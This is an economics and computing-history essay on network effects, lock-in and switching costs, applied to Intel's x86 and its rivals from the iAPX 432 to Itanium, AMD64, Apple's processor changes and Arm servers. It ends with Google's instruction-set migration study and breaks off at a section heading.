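The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, starts with an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. Everyone wants to be on the side most others use. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and afterwards a small payment to individual drivers would not persuade them to switch.

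His formal model, which appeared as a journal article in 1989, has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common kinds of buyer, R and S. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, choose once and keep what they chose. R buyers naturally prefer A and S buyers prefer B, but both kinds value a technology more if more people already have it. If n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are:

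| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S buyer | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

The letters a and b stand for what each technology is worth to a buyer before anyone else has it, and r and s for what each earlier adopter adds. An S buyer gives up B for A when the top-up from A's extra users outweighs the buyer's own taste, which happens when

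n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

Suppose both kinds of buyer prefer their favorite by 10 units and each earlier adopter adds 2. The right-hand side is then 10/2 = 5. If A leads by 5, an S buyer is indifferent. If A leads by 6, S buyers join R buyers in choosing A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens for B if it leads by 6.

Until then, each buyer follows his or her own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses. From any lead x, A's chance of winning is the average of its chances at x − 1 and x + 1. It therefore rises in equal steps from 0 at −6 to 1 at +6:

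chance that A wins = (x + 6) / 12

Each technology wins half the time from a level start. If A starts 3 ahead, its chance of winning is (3 + 6)/12 = 75%. The contest is short, taking 36 buyers on average from a level start and 27 if one side starts 3 ahead. The 75% figure applies if indifferent buyers follow their personal taste. If they choose at random, as in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of the model, the figure rises to 78%.

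A subsidy for the losing side, B, works only if it comes early. When A leads by 6, an S buyer prefers A by 2 units, so a discount of slightly more than 2 units on B would win that buyer back. When A leads by 50, the discount would have to be more than 90 units.

In this example neither technology is better overall. Whichever wins, half the buyers get the one they like less. To show that the market can settle on the worse technology, Arthur used a second version in which all buyers are alike, and Puffert, an economic historian, reproduces its numbers in an overview of the debate. Some of them are:

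| Earlier adopters of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first buyer compares 10 with 4 and takes A. That makes A slightly more attractive to the second buyer, who also takes it, and so does everyone after that. The ninety-first buyer gets 19 units from A but would have got 31 from B if all the earlier buyers had chosen it. This version is closest to the popular story of the 8086 and the 432, in which the stopgap is useful immediately and the ambitious design becomes worthwhile only after people have written good compilers and programs for it. The table assumes that B's value rises faster with adoption, and anyone who tells this story about the 432 has to show that the same was true of it.

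The model simplifies by assuming that nobody owns either technology or can cut its price, that buyers cannot wait, and that they care only about earlier adopters, not later ones. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this research, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) think the last assumption fits products that improve with manufacturing experience better than it fits most standards, whose users keep benefiting as others join. A buyer who expects a small network to grow might accept it for a while. But buyers who expect the current leader to stay ahead will also count its future users, which makes an early lead matter even more than in the model. Arthur noted that if extra adopters eventually stop adding benefit, both technologies can share the market.

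Most of these assumptions did not hold in Intel's market. Intel owned the 8086 and used low prices and promises of compatible successors to win customers. IBM's decision also brought in millions of later buyers, so IBM can't be treated as one buyer in a random queue. Arthur's model is therefore better at explaining why Intel's lead lasted than how Intel got it.

Arthur conceded that the most common real case fits none of his models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and when those conditions change, users and supporting equipment have already adapted to the technology. He gives the programming language FORTRAN as an example. The 8086's memory scheme is also a good example, because its limits became a nuisance only when programs grew.

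### Who pays for going first

Arthur's buyers choose once, but Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, looked at what happens when a new standard arrives after an old one has built up an installed base. If people can move only gradually, those who move first bear most of the burden, because they give up compatibility with everyone else until the others follow. The result can be "excess inertia", in which users stay with the old standard even though, as a group, they would gain more than they lost by switching. Farrell and Klemperer describe later work in which Farrell and Saloner compared such users to penguins that want to dive for fish but fear that the first one in will meet the predators, and to horses tied to one another, which stay put because none can set off alone.

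The opposite error, which Farrell and Saloner called "excess momentum", is also possible. People who adopt a new standard leave existing users with a network that has stopped growing, and they have no reason to count that loss. Suppose 100 newcomers would each gain 3 units by choosing the new standard, while 100 existing users would each lose 5 because the newcomers did not join them. The newcomers choose it, and the two groups together lose 200 units. Farrell and Klemperer show that if existing users cannot switch and newcomers act as a single group, excess momentum is the only possible error. Excess inertia requires several independent newcomers, each waiting for another to adopt the new standard first.

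A seller can take advantage of this by cutting its price temporarily. Farrell and Saloner found that such a cut can keep a rival out permanently, because the extra customers it attracts make the product more valuable after the price goes back up. Announcing a product in advance can also hold back a rival. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study which found that the advance announcement of DIVX, a rival video format, delayed the adoption of DVDs. Intel used both methods in 1980, but nobody has measured how many customers either method kept from Motorola.

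A simple inequality, for illustration only, puts the main quantities together. A user who moves to a new standard alone gains

q − (1 − k)B − c

Here q is how much better the new design is, B is the network benefit the user gets from the old standard, k is the share of that benefit a converter preserves, and c is the switching cost, including the price of any converter. The user moves if the result is above zero. Take q = 10, B = 20 and c = 2:

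| Situation | Calculation | Gain per user |
|---|---|---|
| One user moves, no converter (k = 0) | 10 − 20 − 2 | −12 |
| Everyone moves together | 10 − 2 | 8 |
| One user moves, converter with k = 0.7 | 10 − 6 − 2 | 2 |

In the second row, everyone switches together, so nobody loses the network benefit and everyone gains 8 units. Yet nobody wants to switch first. A converter that preserves 70% of the old benefit solves this problem without any agreement between users. In this example, anything above 60% would be enough.

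The inequality also shows when a better design is locked out. With these values of B and c and no converter, a design with a q above 22 spreads by itself. One with a q between 2 and 22 is locked out, because it does not spread even though users would gain by switching together. If q is below 2, even switching together is not worthwhile, and the new design has lost on its merits. A product that is worse than the old one has a negative q, and no converter can make it worth adopting.

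In practice B is the hardest of these to measure. Andy Grove, who ran Intel for much of the 1980s and 1990s, had a rule of thumb that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better", but that is a businessman's impression. Farrell and Klemperer make a more careful estimate from typewriters. New typists have no habits to unlearn, so their c is close to zero, yet they still choose QWERTY. If another layout is 5% faster and a typist spends a fifth of the working day typing, the faster layout is worth about 1% of earnings, so the benefit of using the same keyboard as everyone else must be worth at least that much. That is more than one would expect, since most typists work at their own desk on their own machine.

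### Converters can help or hurt

Economists usually assume, as in the inequality, that a converter preserves only part of the old network's benefit. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1995) gives the example of the PowerPC, a chip that was faster than Intel's best but ran Intel software no faster than a basic 486. Intel's translator for 8080 programs was such a converter, but customers with assembly-language programs had no converter for moving them to the 432.

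A converter makes it easier for a new standard to get started, but Farrell and Saloner found in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (1992) that converters can leave users as a whole worse off. As Choi explains, the surprising part of their result is that a market with converters can end up less compatible than one without them, because buyers who would have joined the common standard instead choose the one they like better and rely on an imperfect converter for compatibility.

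An invented example shows how the loss arises. Suppose each of 100 people gains 0.2 units from every person on the same standard, so each gets 20 if all of them share one. Forty of them would prefer a different standard by 5 units. If those forty switched without a converter, each would get 8 + 5 = 13, so they stay. A converter then goes on sale for 1 unit and preserves 70% of the benefit between the two groups in both directions. If the forty move together, each now gets 8 + 8.4 + 5 − 1 = 20.4, just above 20, so they leave. Each of the sixty who stay gets 12 + 5.6 = 17.6. In total, the forty gain 16 units and the sixty lose 144.

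Whoever controls a standard also has some control over converters. The 1992 paper found that a firm that is the only supplier of a technology may want to make conversion costly. Intel fits this only partly, because in the 1970s it needed conversion from its own 8080 to be cheap. Its customers could otherwise go to Zilog.

Choi examined who pays for a two-way converter. Existing users and newcomers would each rather the other group bought it. Existing users lose little by waiting, because at first few people are on the new standard, whereas newcomers without a converter are immediately cut off from the whole installed base. If that base is large enough, newcomers keep paying for converters even after they become the majority. If existing users do pay, they do so later than would be best for everyone, because they ignore what newcomers would gain.

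*Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, a later paper, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It models markets for digital goods and finds that unless network effects are very large, the established firm and the newcomer agree to supply converters cheaply to everyone. Both firms profit, partly because they then compete less on price, and users sometimes gain too. Network effects were probably that large in the 8086's market in the mid-1980s, because for most buyers the available software was the main reason to own a PC.

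### What counts as a mistake?

The models show that people can get stuck with a worse standard. Whether they ever have is a separate dispute that began with the typewriter. As Puffert recounts, the economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won largely because typing schools happened to teach fast eight-finger typing on it first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could hire trained typists, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. By David's account, the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s was clearly better but never caught on. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the experiments behind the claims for Dvorak were dubious, and they cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. They said less about typing schools, and Puffert thinks nobody has established how much training the typewriter makers provided.

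Five years later they turned this into a general test. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence, meaning the lasting effect of early choices:

- **First degree:** an early choice persists but does no harm. Someone who once parted their hair on the left may do so for life, and lose nothing by it.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they made it. People may regret it, but they did not make a mistake given what they knew.
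- **Third degree:** the outcome is worse, and people had, or still have, a feasible way to recognize this and get the better one. The error is "remediable".

Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate their three degrees of path dependence with the VHS and Beta video formats. If the two were equally good, VHS's victory did no harm. If Beta became better only later, buyers made an honest mistake. The error was avoidable only if people could already tell that Beta was better, or if everyone today would gain from switching after paying all the costs, including the cost of organizing the switch. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that only an avoidable error conflicts with standard economics, and they doubt that such errors are common, because somebody can usually make money by correcting them.

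In Arthur's second table, for instance, the owner of B could sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later. Suppose payoffs rise evenly between the listed points. If nobody has bought A yet, the owner needs to pay the first 20 buyers a total of about 63 units to make B as attractive as A. The owner can earn this back because later buyers value B much more. If 50 people already have A, the owner needs to pay about 207 units, spread over 37 buyers. This could still work, but it costs more than three times as much, and the owner must be confident enough in the later payoffs to risk the money.

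Paul David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, considers this style of argument circular. He was mainly responding to the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked why no insurance company with 3,000 typists had found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David answered that she was assuming that markets correct their failures, which is the point at issue. A switch that is unprofitable for one firm while everybody else keeps the old standard may still be profitable if everyone switches. An observer who sees that nobody is moving can infer that the gain from moving alone is negative, but not whether moving together would be worthwhile. In the inequality, the gain from moving alone could be −12 whether the gain from moving together is 8 or −2.

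David underrates McCloskey's question. A firm with 3,000 typists can switch them all at once and keep much of the network benefit inside the firm, so its refusal to switch is stronger evidence about the keyboard than one typist's refusal would be. The evidence is not conclusive, because the firm would still have to retrain new hires.

David also objected to where the skeptics placed the burden of proof. They wanted people like him to measure the loss from the wrong standard, which means simulating a world that never existed. He thought the skeptics could just as well be asked to show that the loss was small. He proposed a more modest test, looking for branch points in the history of a technology. A researcher should show that several paths were open, that each would have lasted once people were on it, and that nobody chose the path for its long-term effects, either because many people acted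 separately or because the one decisive actor had other things in mind. To claim that the market failed as well, the researcher must show that the feedback that kept people on the path also stopped prices from guiding them to the best one.

Puffert observes that the two sides mean different things by lock-in. David and Arthur mean a stable outcome that, if bad, nobody can profitably correct. Liebowitz and Margolis look for bad outcomes that somebody could correct. In many of the best-known cases, people could not foresee the results of their choice, and both sides can accept those cases.

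Remediability is too strict a condition for judging whether a stopgap can shut out a better design. Users can be stuck with a worse design even if nobody could have known better. But Liebowitz and Margolis were right to ask for proof that the loser was better, since the case for Dvorak weakened considerably when they checked it. Farrell and Klemperer offer a practical way to organize the evidence, using two separate questions. The first is whether the winner passed a fair test when the market settled on it, both against the products then on sale and against what people would want later. The second is whether switching now would be worthwhile, given everything users have already invested.

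### Would the 432 have won without the 8086?

The 8086 is to blame for the 432's failure only if customers for whom the 432 was the better buy rejected it because of 8086 software. The 432 was slow and expensive, so it was the better buy for few customers. It lost fairly in 1981 by Farrell and Klemperer's first test, because customers could buy the 68000 instead.

If 8086 software had been the 432's main problem, the 432 should have done best among customers who did not need that software. The companies that built computers around the 68000 come closest to a controlled experiment on this. Apple, Apollo, Sun and Hewlett-Packard had all given up compatibility with the 8086, so they got no network benefit from it. They were also building expensive or ambitious machines, for which protection between programs might have been worth paying for. Yet none of them built its main product line on the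 432. Apollo's decision is weak evidence because the company had to choose before the 432 was properly available, but Apple's Macintosh did not come out until 1984.

The 432 would not have won the IBM PC even if the 8086 had never existed. IBM's engineers needed a cheap processor that was already in full production, and the 432 was neither. Without the 8088, IBM would have had to wait for the 68000, take Zilog's Z8000, or make do with an 8-bit chip. Intel might even have had less money to finish the 432, since it would have had no 16-bit chip to sell in the meantime. The 432 also fails David's test, because it was not an option for a maker of personal computers in 1980.

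Intel chose the compatible design that became the 386 over a second-generation 432. Because Intel owned both designs, Liebowitz and Margolis's reasoning implies that it had an incentive to subsidize the 432 through its early years if it expected the 432 to become the better design. Its decision not to might mean that its managers thought a corrected 432 would still be too slow. It might equally mean that they thought customers would refuse any chip that could not run their existing programs, however good it was. The stopgap shut out its intended replacement only in the second case.

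Deciding between these explanations would require evidence from inside Intel about the performance its engineers predicted for the second-generation 432, what the planned chip would have cost, and the reasons managers gave for rejecting it. Records from customers who tried the 432 would also help if any of them said they liked it but turned it down for lack of 8086 software. The technical studies support the first explanation, because they found that even a corrected 432 would have been considerably slower than its rivals. Some customers might have accepted the lower speed for the sake of protection, but probably too few to make the 432 a standard.

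### Was the 68000 the better design that was shut out?

The case for the 68000 is stronger because the chip worked well and programmers preferred it. Whether it was better depends on the date. It was not better for the machine IBM wanted to build in 1980, because it cost too much and was not ready. The 8088 was therefore a reasonable choice among the chips on sale.

The 8086 design suited IBM's engineers, who were designing a small machine, better than it suited later users, who within a few years wanted programs that were constrained by its 64 KB memory blocks. Farrell and Klemperer call this kind of problem excess early power, where the first adopters' needs count for too much because everyone else has to follow them. They compare it to the New Hampshire primary, which gives one small state unusual influence over American presidential elections. IBM might have chosen differently if the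 8088's price had included the trouble the chip would cause programmers in 1985, but nobody in 1980 was in a position to charge that price.

IBM's decision fits David's description of a branch point well. A company willing to wait could have built a personal computer on the 68000 or the Z8000, and either chip could have attracted a lasting body of software. IBM chose on price, availability and familiarity. Its sales forecast was so modest that its engineers can hardly have thought they were choosing the instruction set for most of the world's computers.

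For the same reason, it is difficult to call the outcome an avoidable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. Motorola could have cheaply made a version with an 8-bit bus, which it had refused to do. That would have removed IBM's objection about memory, though not the one about volume production. But Motorola's managers would have had to know in about 1979 how much the order would be worth. If the 68000 was the better long-term choice, this was a second-degree case, a loss that people could recognize only afterwards.

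By the time Apple was buying the 68000 for the Macintosh, the chip's price was no longer a serious obstacle, but the software written for the PC was. Farrell and Klemperer note that Apple was the only personal computer maker to thrive outside the IBM-compatible standard. Research they cite suggests that users are less willing to leave an established standard if they expect those who leave to scatter among several rivals. 68000 machines from different makers were not compatible, so a customer who left the PC joined one company's small network and gained little from the others. The 8086 therefore kept its market partly because the 68000's supporters failed to agree on a common system.

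A firm verdict would require sales or survey data from the mid-1980s on similarly priced machines, showing how many buyers would have chosen a 68000 computer if it had run the same programs. It would also require an estimate of how much programmers' time the 64 KB blocks took up and how much software went unwritten because of them, to compare with the cost of converting existing programs. Without these, the evidence supports at most a partial lock-out. The 68000 did well in workstations, whose buyers did not depend on PC software, but probably lost sales to offices that did.

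## How did later challengers to Intel's standard fare?

The 432 and the 68000 came out before much software existed for the 8086. From the mid-1980s onward, a new processor had to compete with PC processors that already ran an enormous number of programs. Several companies, including Intel, still introduced new designs. These differed in what they offered and in how buyers could move old programs to them, so they are better evidence about lock-out than the 432 alone.

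### Intel's own alternatives

Intel kept developing the 432's ideas alongside the 386. According to *The complex history of the Intel i960 RISC processor*, it had three unrelated 32-bit processors in development in the early 1980s: the 386, a continuation of the 432, and a design resembling DEC's VAX. A task force was supposed to choose one, but it merged the 432 and the VAX-like design into the project that became the i960 and let the 386 continue. The 386 team felt like the "stepchild", and IBM, its main customer, was so unenthusiastic that the team feared cancellation. So the 386's ability to run 8086 software had not yet secured its future at Intel.

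The i960 of 1988 was Intel's first RISC (reduced instruction set computer) processor, a type of chip with many registers and simple instructions that mostly take one clock cycle each. Intel sold four versions, from a plain one at $174 to a military one at $2,400, but all four used the same silicon. Every i960 of that generation therefore contained the circuits for the 432's object protection, though most customers bought a version that didn't use them.

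Intel at first kept the fully protected version for BiiN, a joint venture with Siemens that sold fault-tolerant computers for $43,000 to $815,000. BiiN closed in 1989, fifteen months after its founding, after spending $430 million and 1,700 person-years of work. Incompatibility with PC software is very unlikely to have been the reason, because companies did not buy such machines to run PC programs. The protected version was later used in the F-22 fighter. Intel never offered it to ordinary computer makers, so nobody found out whether they would have wanted the 432's protection in a reasonably fast chip.

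The plain versions of the i960 did well in laser printers and graphics terminals, where the manufacturer writes all the software. In 1994 the i960 was the best-selling RISC chip in the world. Analysts suspected that Intel had steered it towards such products to protect the 386, though Intel said it was after the larger market. As PC sales grew, Intel moved much of the i960 team to the Pentium Pro. The i960 fell behind its competitors, and Intel ended production in 2007. The i960's customers had no x86 programs to protect, but x86 earned so much more money that Intel moved the engineers to it. The economists' models mostly leave out this form of lock-out.

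The failure of Intel's i860, a RISC chip launched in 1989, was simpler. It had about a million transistors and a theoretical peak of 60 to 80 million floating-point operations a second. Skilled programmers writing code by hand got about 40 million, and code from most compilers barely reached 10 million. The i860 relied on the compiler to put instructions in the best order, but a compiler cannot predict how long each memory access will take. Switching between programs was also slow, sometimes taking almost 2,000 clock cycles. The i860 could not run x86 software, and Andy Grove later admitted that Intel had confused customers about which chip it backed by launching the i860 at about the same time as the compatible 486. But the i860 performed so poorly that it would have had trouble competing with other RISC chips even without the 486.

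### The Pentium Pro takes over its rivals' methods

Other companies' RISC chips were a more serious threat. By the early 1990s Sun, MIPS, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and DEC all had one, and these chips had a real speed advantage. In 1991 two DEC engineers, Dileep Bhandarkar and Douglas Clark, compared a MIPS machine with a VAX that had a similar internal organization. The VAX, whose instructions were at least as complicated as the 8086's, took on average 2.7 times as many clock cycles as the MIPS machine to run the same programs.

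Intel responded in November 1995 with the Pentium Pro, which accepts x86 instructions but does not execute them directly. Its decoders break each one into simpler steps called micro-operations. For example, an instruction that adds a register to a number in memory becomes separate steps to load the number, add the register and store the result. The chip holds up to 40 of these steps and runs each as soon as its inputs are available, regardless of order. It stores results temporarily in 40 hidden registers, because x86 programs can name only eight and would otherwise overwrite values still in use. It then commits the results in the original order, so the program gets the same results as if its instructions had run in that order.

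A year before the Pentium Pro, Intel's small rival NexGen had sold an x86 chip that worked on the same principle. The Pentium Pro beat every RISC chip on a standard test of integer performance, but RISC chips soon retook that lead, and they had never lost their lead in floating-point work. Robert Colwell, one of the Pentium Pro's chief designers, had spent years measuring what was wrong with the 432.

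The translation circuits took up space and power, but their share of the chip shrank as transistors got cheaper. The RISC makers' advantage also shrank, because most of it came from ways of organizing a processor that Intel could copy without changing the instruction set. PC sales also paid for larger design teams than most RISC companies could afford. In the switching inequality, q fell because the old design was improving, while the network benefit of x86 kept rising.

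Microsoft had made a version of Windows NT for DEC's Alpha, one of the fastest chips of the decade, but most Windows programs existed only in x86 form. DEC tried to solve this problem with FX!32, a converter it released in 1996. FX!32 interpreted an x86 program the first time it ran and recorded which parts ran. It then translated those parts into Alpha code in the background and saved the result for later runs. DEC's engineers reported that a translated program on a 500 MHz Alpha ran about as fast as the original on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro. The converter worked, but someone with only x86 programs gained almost nothing by buying the more expensive Alpha machine. Support for Windows on the Alpha ended in 1999.

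### Itanium and AMD64

Itanium is the closest repeat of the 432's history. Hewlett-Packard began the research behind it in 1989 and partnered with Intel in 1994. Both companies expected customers to need 64-bit processors soon, because a program using 32-bit addresses can reach only 4 GB of memory. Intel chose a new design for that transition rather than extending x86 again.

Itanium's designers wanted the compiler to find instructions that could run at the same time, so that the chip would not need the complicated circuits the Pentium Pro used to reorder instructions. Instructions came in 128-bit bundles, each holding three 41-bit instructions and a 5-bit code that specified the kinds of instruction and where the processor had to wait for earlier results. The compiler therefore had to guess the delays in advance, which the i860's compilers had already failed to do well. Itanium could be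 very fast on scientific calculations, which follow a regular pattern, but was less impressive on ordinary business software, which constantly branches and waits for memory.

The first Itanium was due in 1998 and came out in 2001. It had circuits for running x86 programs, but in a test that year it ran them at best about as fast as a 100 MHz Pentium. Intel was then selling Pentiums that ran at more than 1,000 MHz. It later replaced the x86 circuits with a faster software translator.

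AMD, which also made x86 chips, took the opposite approach. It widened the existing registers to 64 bits, doubled their number from eight to sixteen, and reused sixteen old one-byte instruction codes to mark the new forms. A processor with this extension, now usually called AMD64, can run a 64-bit operating system and switch to an older mode to run 32-bit programs at full speed without translation. AMD gave up some compatibility, since programs written for the 8086's original 16-bit mode cannot run directly under a 64-bit operating system.

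The first AMD64 chip went on sale in April 2003, and in February 2004 Intel announced that it would adopt the extension. Colwell later wrote that the Pentium 4 already contained Intel's own 64-bit version of x86, but that management had it disabled because selling it would have suggested a lack of confidence in Itanium. In 2007, by Gartner's count, customers bought about 55,000 Itanium servers and 8.4 million x86 servers. Intel shipped the last Itaniums in 2021.

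Compatibility clearly decided which 64-bit design won, but it is harder to say that it kept out a better one. Most buyers wanted more memory, and AMD64 gave them that without requiring them to replace anything. Itanium had advantages that the 432 never had, including Microsoft's support and a large customer in Hewlett-Packard. Compaq and Silicon Graphics had even decided to drop their own high-end RISC chips for it. Without AMD, Intel might have been able to push server customers onto Itanium by refusing to extend x86. AMD was in the x86 market partly because IBM had insisted in the early 1980s on a second manufacturer for the processor in its PC.

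AMD64 chips also brought one of the 432's protections into ordinary PCs by letting the operating system mark areas of memory as data that the processor must not execute. Microsoft turned this on for parts of Windows in 2004. Customers got it as part of an upgrade they were buying for other reasons.

### Apple changes processors three times

Apple moved the Macintosh from the 68000 family to the PowerPC in 1994 and to Intel's x86 in 2006. In 2020 it began moving to its own Arm chips, which use an instruction set that the British company Arm licenses to chip makers. For each move, Apple supplied software that ran old programs on the new machines.

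When Apple moved to Intel, it provided a translator called Rosetta, which converted PowerPC code while the program was running. The PowerPC had 32 general registers and the first Intel Macs had only eight, so Rosetta had to keep most of the program's values in memory. PowerPC programs also stored the high part of a number first, so Rosetta had to keep reversing bytes to match the order Intel had taken from the Datapoint terminal. Demanding programs such as Photoshop ran at roughly half their speed on the previous iMac, and their users had to wait until 2007 for a native version.

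Rosetta 2, the translator for Apple's Arm chips, had an easier task and does more of its work in advance:

1. When a user first opens an Intel program, Rosetta 2 translates the program's code into Arm instructions and saves the result on disk. Later launches use the saved copy.
2. Each of the 16 x86 registers gets an Arm register of its own, since Arm has 31. Many instructions then have a direct equivalent. Adding a register to a number in memory takes three Arm instructions, because Arm can do arithmetic only on registers.
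3. Some programs, such as web browsers, generate new machine code as they run. Rosetta 2 cannot translate this beforehand, so it does so when the program is about to use it.
4. When the program asks the core of the operating system to do something, such as read a file, that work runs as native Arm code.

One difference between the chips would have been slow to handle in software. Suppose that one processor core writes a result to memory and then sets a flag to mark it as ready. On x86, any other core that reads the flag as set and then reads the result will get the new value. Arm guarantees this only if the program uses special instructions, which a translator would have to add around a large share of memory accesses. Apple instead gave its chips a mode that follows the x86 rule, and switches it on for translated programs. It could do this because it designed both the processor and the translator.

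In late 2020, early results from the Geekbench 5 test gave Apple's first Arm laptop a score of 1,687 for native code on one core and 1,313 for translated code, or 78% as much. A converter's speed cost sets a simple threshold. If translated programs keep a fraction t of the new chip's speed, they run faster than before only if

speed of new chip / speed of old chip > 1 / t

With t at 0.78, the new chip must be at least 1.28 times as fast as the old one to match it on translated programs. Apple's chip comfortably exceeded that, and even its translated score was higher than that of any Intel Mac then on sale. If translation halves the speed, the new chip must be twice as fast. DEC's Alpha ran translated programs only about as fast as the old chip ran them directly.

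Apple also stopped selling Intel Macs in 2023, so developers knew that anyone who bought a new Mac would have an Arm chip, and customers did not have to wait for one another to switch. Microsoft had much less success when it first tried to move Windows to Arm in 2012. Windows RT had no converter, so it could not run the desktop programs people already owned. The tablets were also slower than Intel laptops, which left customers little reason to give up those programs. Within a year Microsoft wrote off $900 million, mostly on unsold tablets.

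### In phones, x86 was the latecomer

Arm had become a major standard long before either company used it for personal computers. Engineers at Acorn, a British computer maker, designed the first Arm chip in the mid-1980s. It used very little power, which mattered more in a battery-powered phone than in a desktop computer. Nokia's use of Arm chips in the late 1990s helped make them the usual choice for mobile phones. Phone makers wrote their own software, and nobody expected a phone to run PC programs, so x86's installed base gave it almost no advantage in that market.

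Intel had a chance to supply the processor for the first iPhone, released in 2007. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, said in 2013 that Apple had offered a price below what Intel expected the chip to cost. The cost estimate was wrong, and sales were about a hundred times larger than anyone had forecast. Like IBM's engineers in 1980, Intel was making an ordinary commercial decision with little idea of how much depended on it. Intel had also acquired an Arm business from DEC in 1997, but sold most of it in 2006.

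Intel's x86 chips were the incompatible newcomers when they reached Android phones in 2012. Most Android apps came in a form that could run on either x86 or Arm processors, and Intel supplied a translator for those containing Arm machine code. Its mobile division still lost more than $4 billion in 2014, and Intel dropped its main phone chips in 2016. Lock-out explains only part of this failure. Apps were a smaller obstacle for Intel than PC programs had been for Arm, but Intel's chips offered phone makers no large advantage, and its rivals were better at putting the processor and the cellular modem on one chip.

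### Arm reaches the data center

Servers were harder for Arm, because companies already had x86 software for them. Several firms tried to sell Arm server chips in the 2010s and gave up. Qualcomm launched one in late 2017 and had largely abandoned it within a year. Arm made progress when cloud companies designed their own chips. Amazon introduced Graviton in 2018 and said that the second version gave customers up to 40% more performance for their money than comparable x86 machines. Customers could test this cheaply by renting a Graviton machine for an hour.

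Arm's share of server processors rose quickly in 2026. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* (2026) puts it above 20% for the first time. *NVIDIA Vera CPU助攻！Arm市占2027年看衝3成 挑戰Intel、AMD版圖* (蘇, 2026) reports TrendForce's estimate of just over 10% for 2025 and its forecast of 30% for 2027.

Other published figures are much larger. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) puts servers without x86 processors at roughly 45% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But revenue includes the price of the whole machine, and an AI server contains graphics processors that cost far more than the chip running the operating system. Wang (2026), *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*, reports Arm's own claim about the largest cloud companies, which are the customers most likely to design Arm chips themselves. In units, x86 is still well ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45 percent of data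 center market revenue* cites an estimate by Dean McCarron of Mercury Research that Intel and AMD shipped nearly 20 million data center processors in 2025, while Nvidia was on course to ship four million of its Arm chips in 2026.

More than half of Arm's share comes from Nvidia. ServerNews' *TrendForce* (2026) gives Intel about 50% of the year's shipments, AMD 27%, Nvidia 12%, Amazon 4% and Google 3%. Nvidia sells many of its Arm processors as part of complete AI systems, which customers buy for the graphics processors. In early 2025, Arm's share of all processors, PCs included, rose to 11.9%, and Mercury Research linked the rise to Nvidia's AI systems, according to CRN's *‘Surge’ In Nvidia Grace CPUs Contributes To Record Arm Market Share Estimate*. Shortages of Intel chips also helped Arm. 蘇 notes that Intel's new server chips were late and its factories could not meet demand for the older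 ones. Much of Arm's growth in 2026 therefore did not require anyone to prefer Arm to x86 for existing work.

### What it took to move Google's software

Google's adoption of Arm is better evidence that users are less tied to an established instruction set than they once were. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 38,156 changes that Google's engineers and their tools made to the company's code while adding support for Arm. Google kept x86 too, so that its scheduling system could send most jobs to whichever machines were free. It had the source code and could recompile everything, so it did not use a binary translator.

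The engineers had expected porting their oldest and largest programs to be a "herculean task". Often almost nothing in a program would build at first, but a few small repairs to shared components then fixed many problems at once. Very few of the changes touched the programs' own code:

| Kind of change | Number | Share of all changes | Made by automatic tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, packaging and release settings | 32,204 | 84% | 95% |
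| Settings for running tests | 1,303 | 3% | 53% |
| Reversals and clean-up | 940 | 2% | 58% |
| Settings for running programs on the servers | 757 | 2% | 1% |
| Monitoring and performance analysis | 645 | 2% | 0% |
| Tools for the migration itself | 644 | 2% | 2% |
| Program code | 378 | 1% | about 14% |
| Everything else | 1,285 | 3% | about 3% |

Many changes added only one line, which made the build system produce an Arm version. Only 12 dealt with the difference in memory ordering that Apple handled in hardware. Google had run tools for years that detect memory-ordering bugs, so its engineers had fixed many of them before the migration began.

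Automatic tools made about 84% of the changes, but those changes accounted for only 14% of the changed lines. The tools were conventional programs following fixed rules, not AI. Another system ran the new Arm versions on real servers and compared their crashes and errors with those of the x86 versions. If an Arm version did worse, the system took it off Arm machines, reported the problem and tried again 30 days later. In the final phase, fewer than 0.8% of programs had to go back to x86.

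AI played a smaller part. Christopher and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the changes into categories, and made an agent with the same model to fix programs that failed to build or pass their tests on Arm. To test the agent, they undid 245 of the historical changes, and it fixed the resulting failures in 30% of cases. Some of those fixes may have contained errors the tests did not catch. Models have improved a great deal since, so current ones would probably do better.

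The study does not give the number of engineer-hours, so we don't know how much work the switch took. The project took several years and had covered about 30,000 packages, with more than 100,000 in the long tail that Google set out to address. Google is also unusually well placed to switch, because nearly all its code is in one place and it has extensive automatic tests. A hospital cannot recompile a program whose supplier went bankrupt in 2005. The project also dealt with ordinary server programs, not the specialized code that runs on AI chips. Still, smaller organizations benefit from work that others have done. Christopher and colleagues note that 98% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, build for RISC-V, a newer instruction set that Debian made an official target only in 2023.

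### Intel tries to drop the oldest parts of x86

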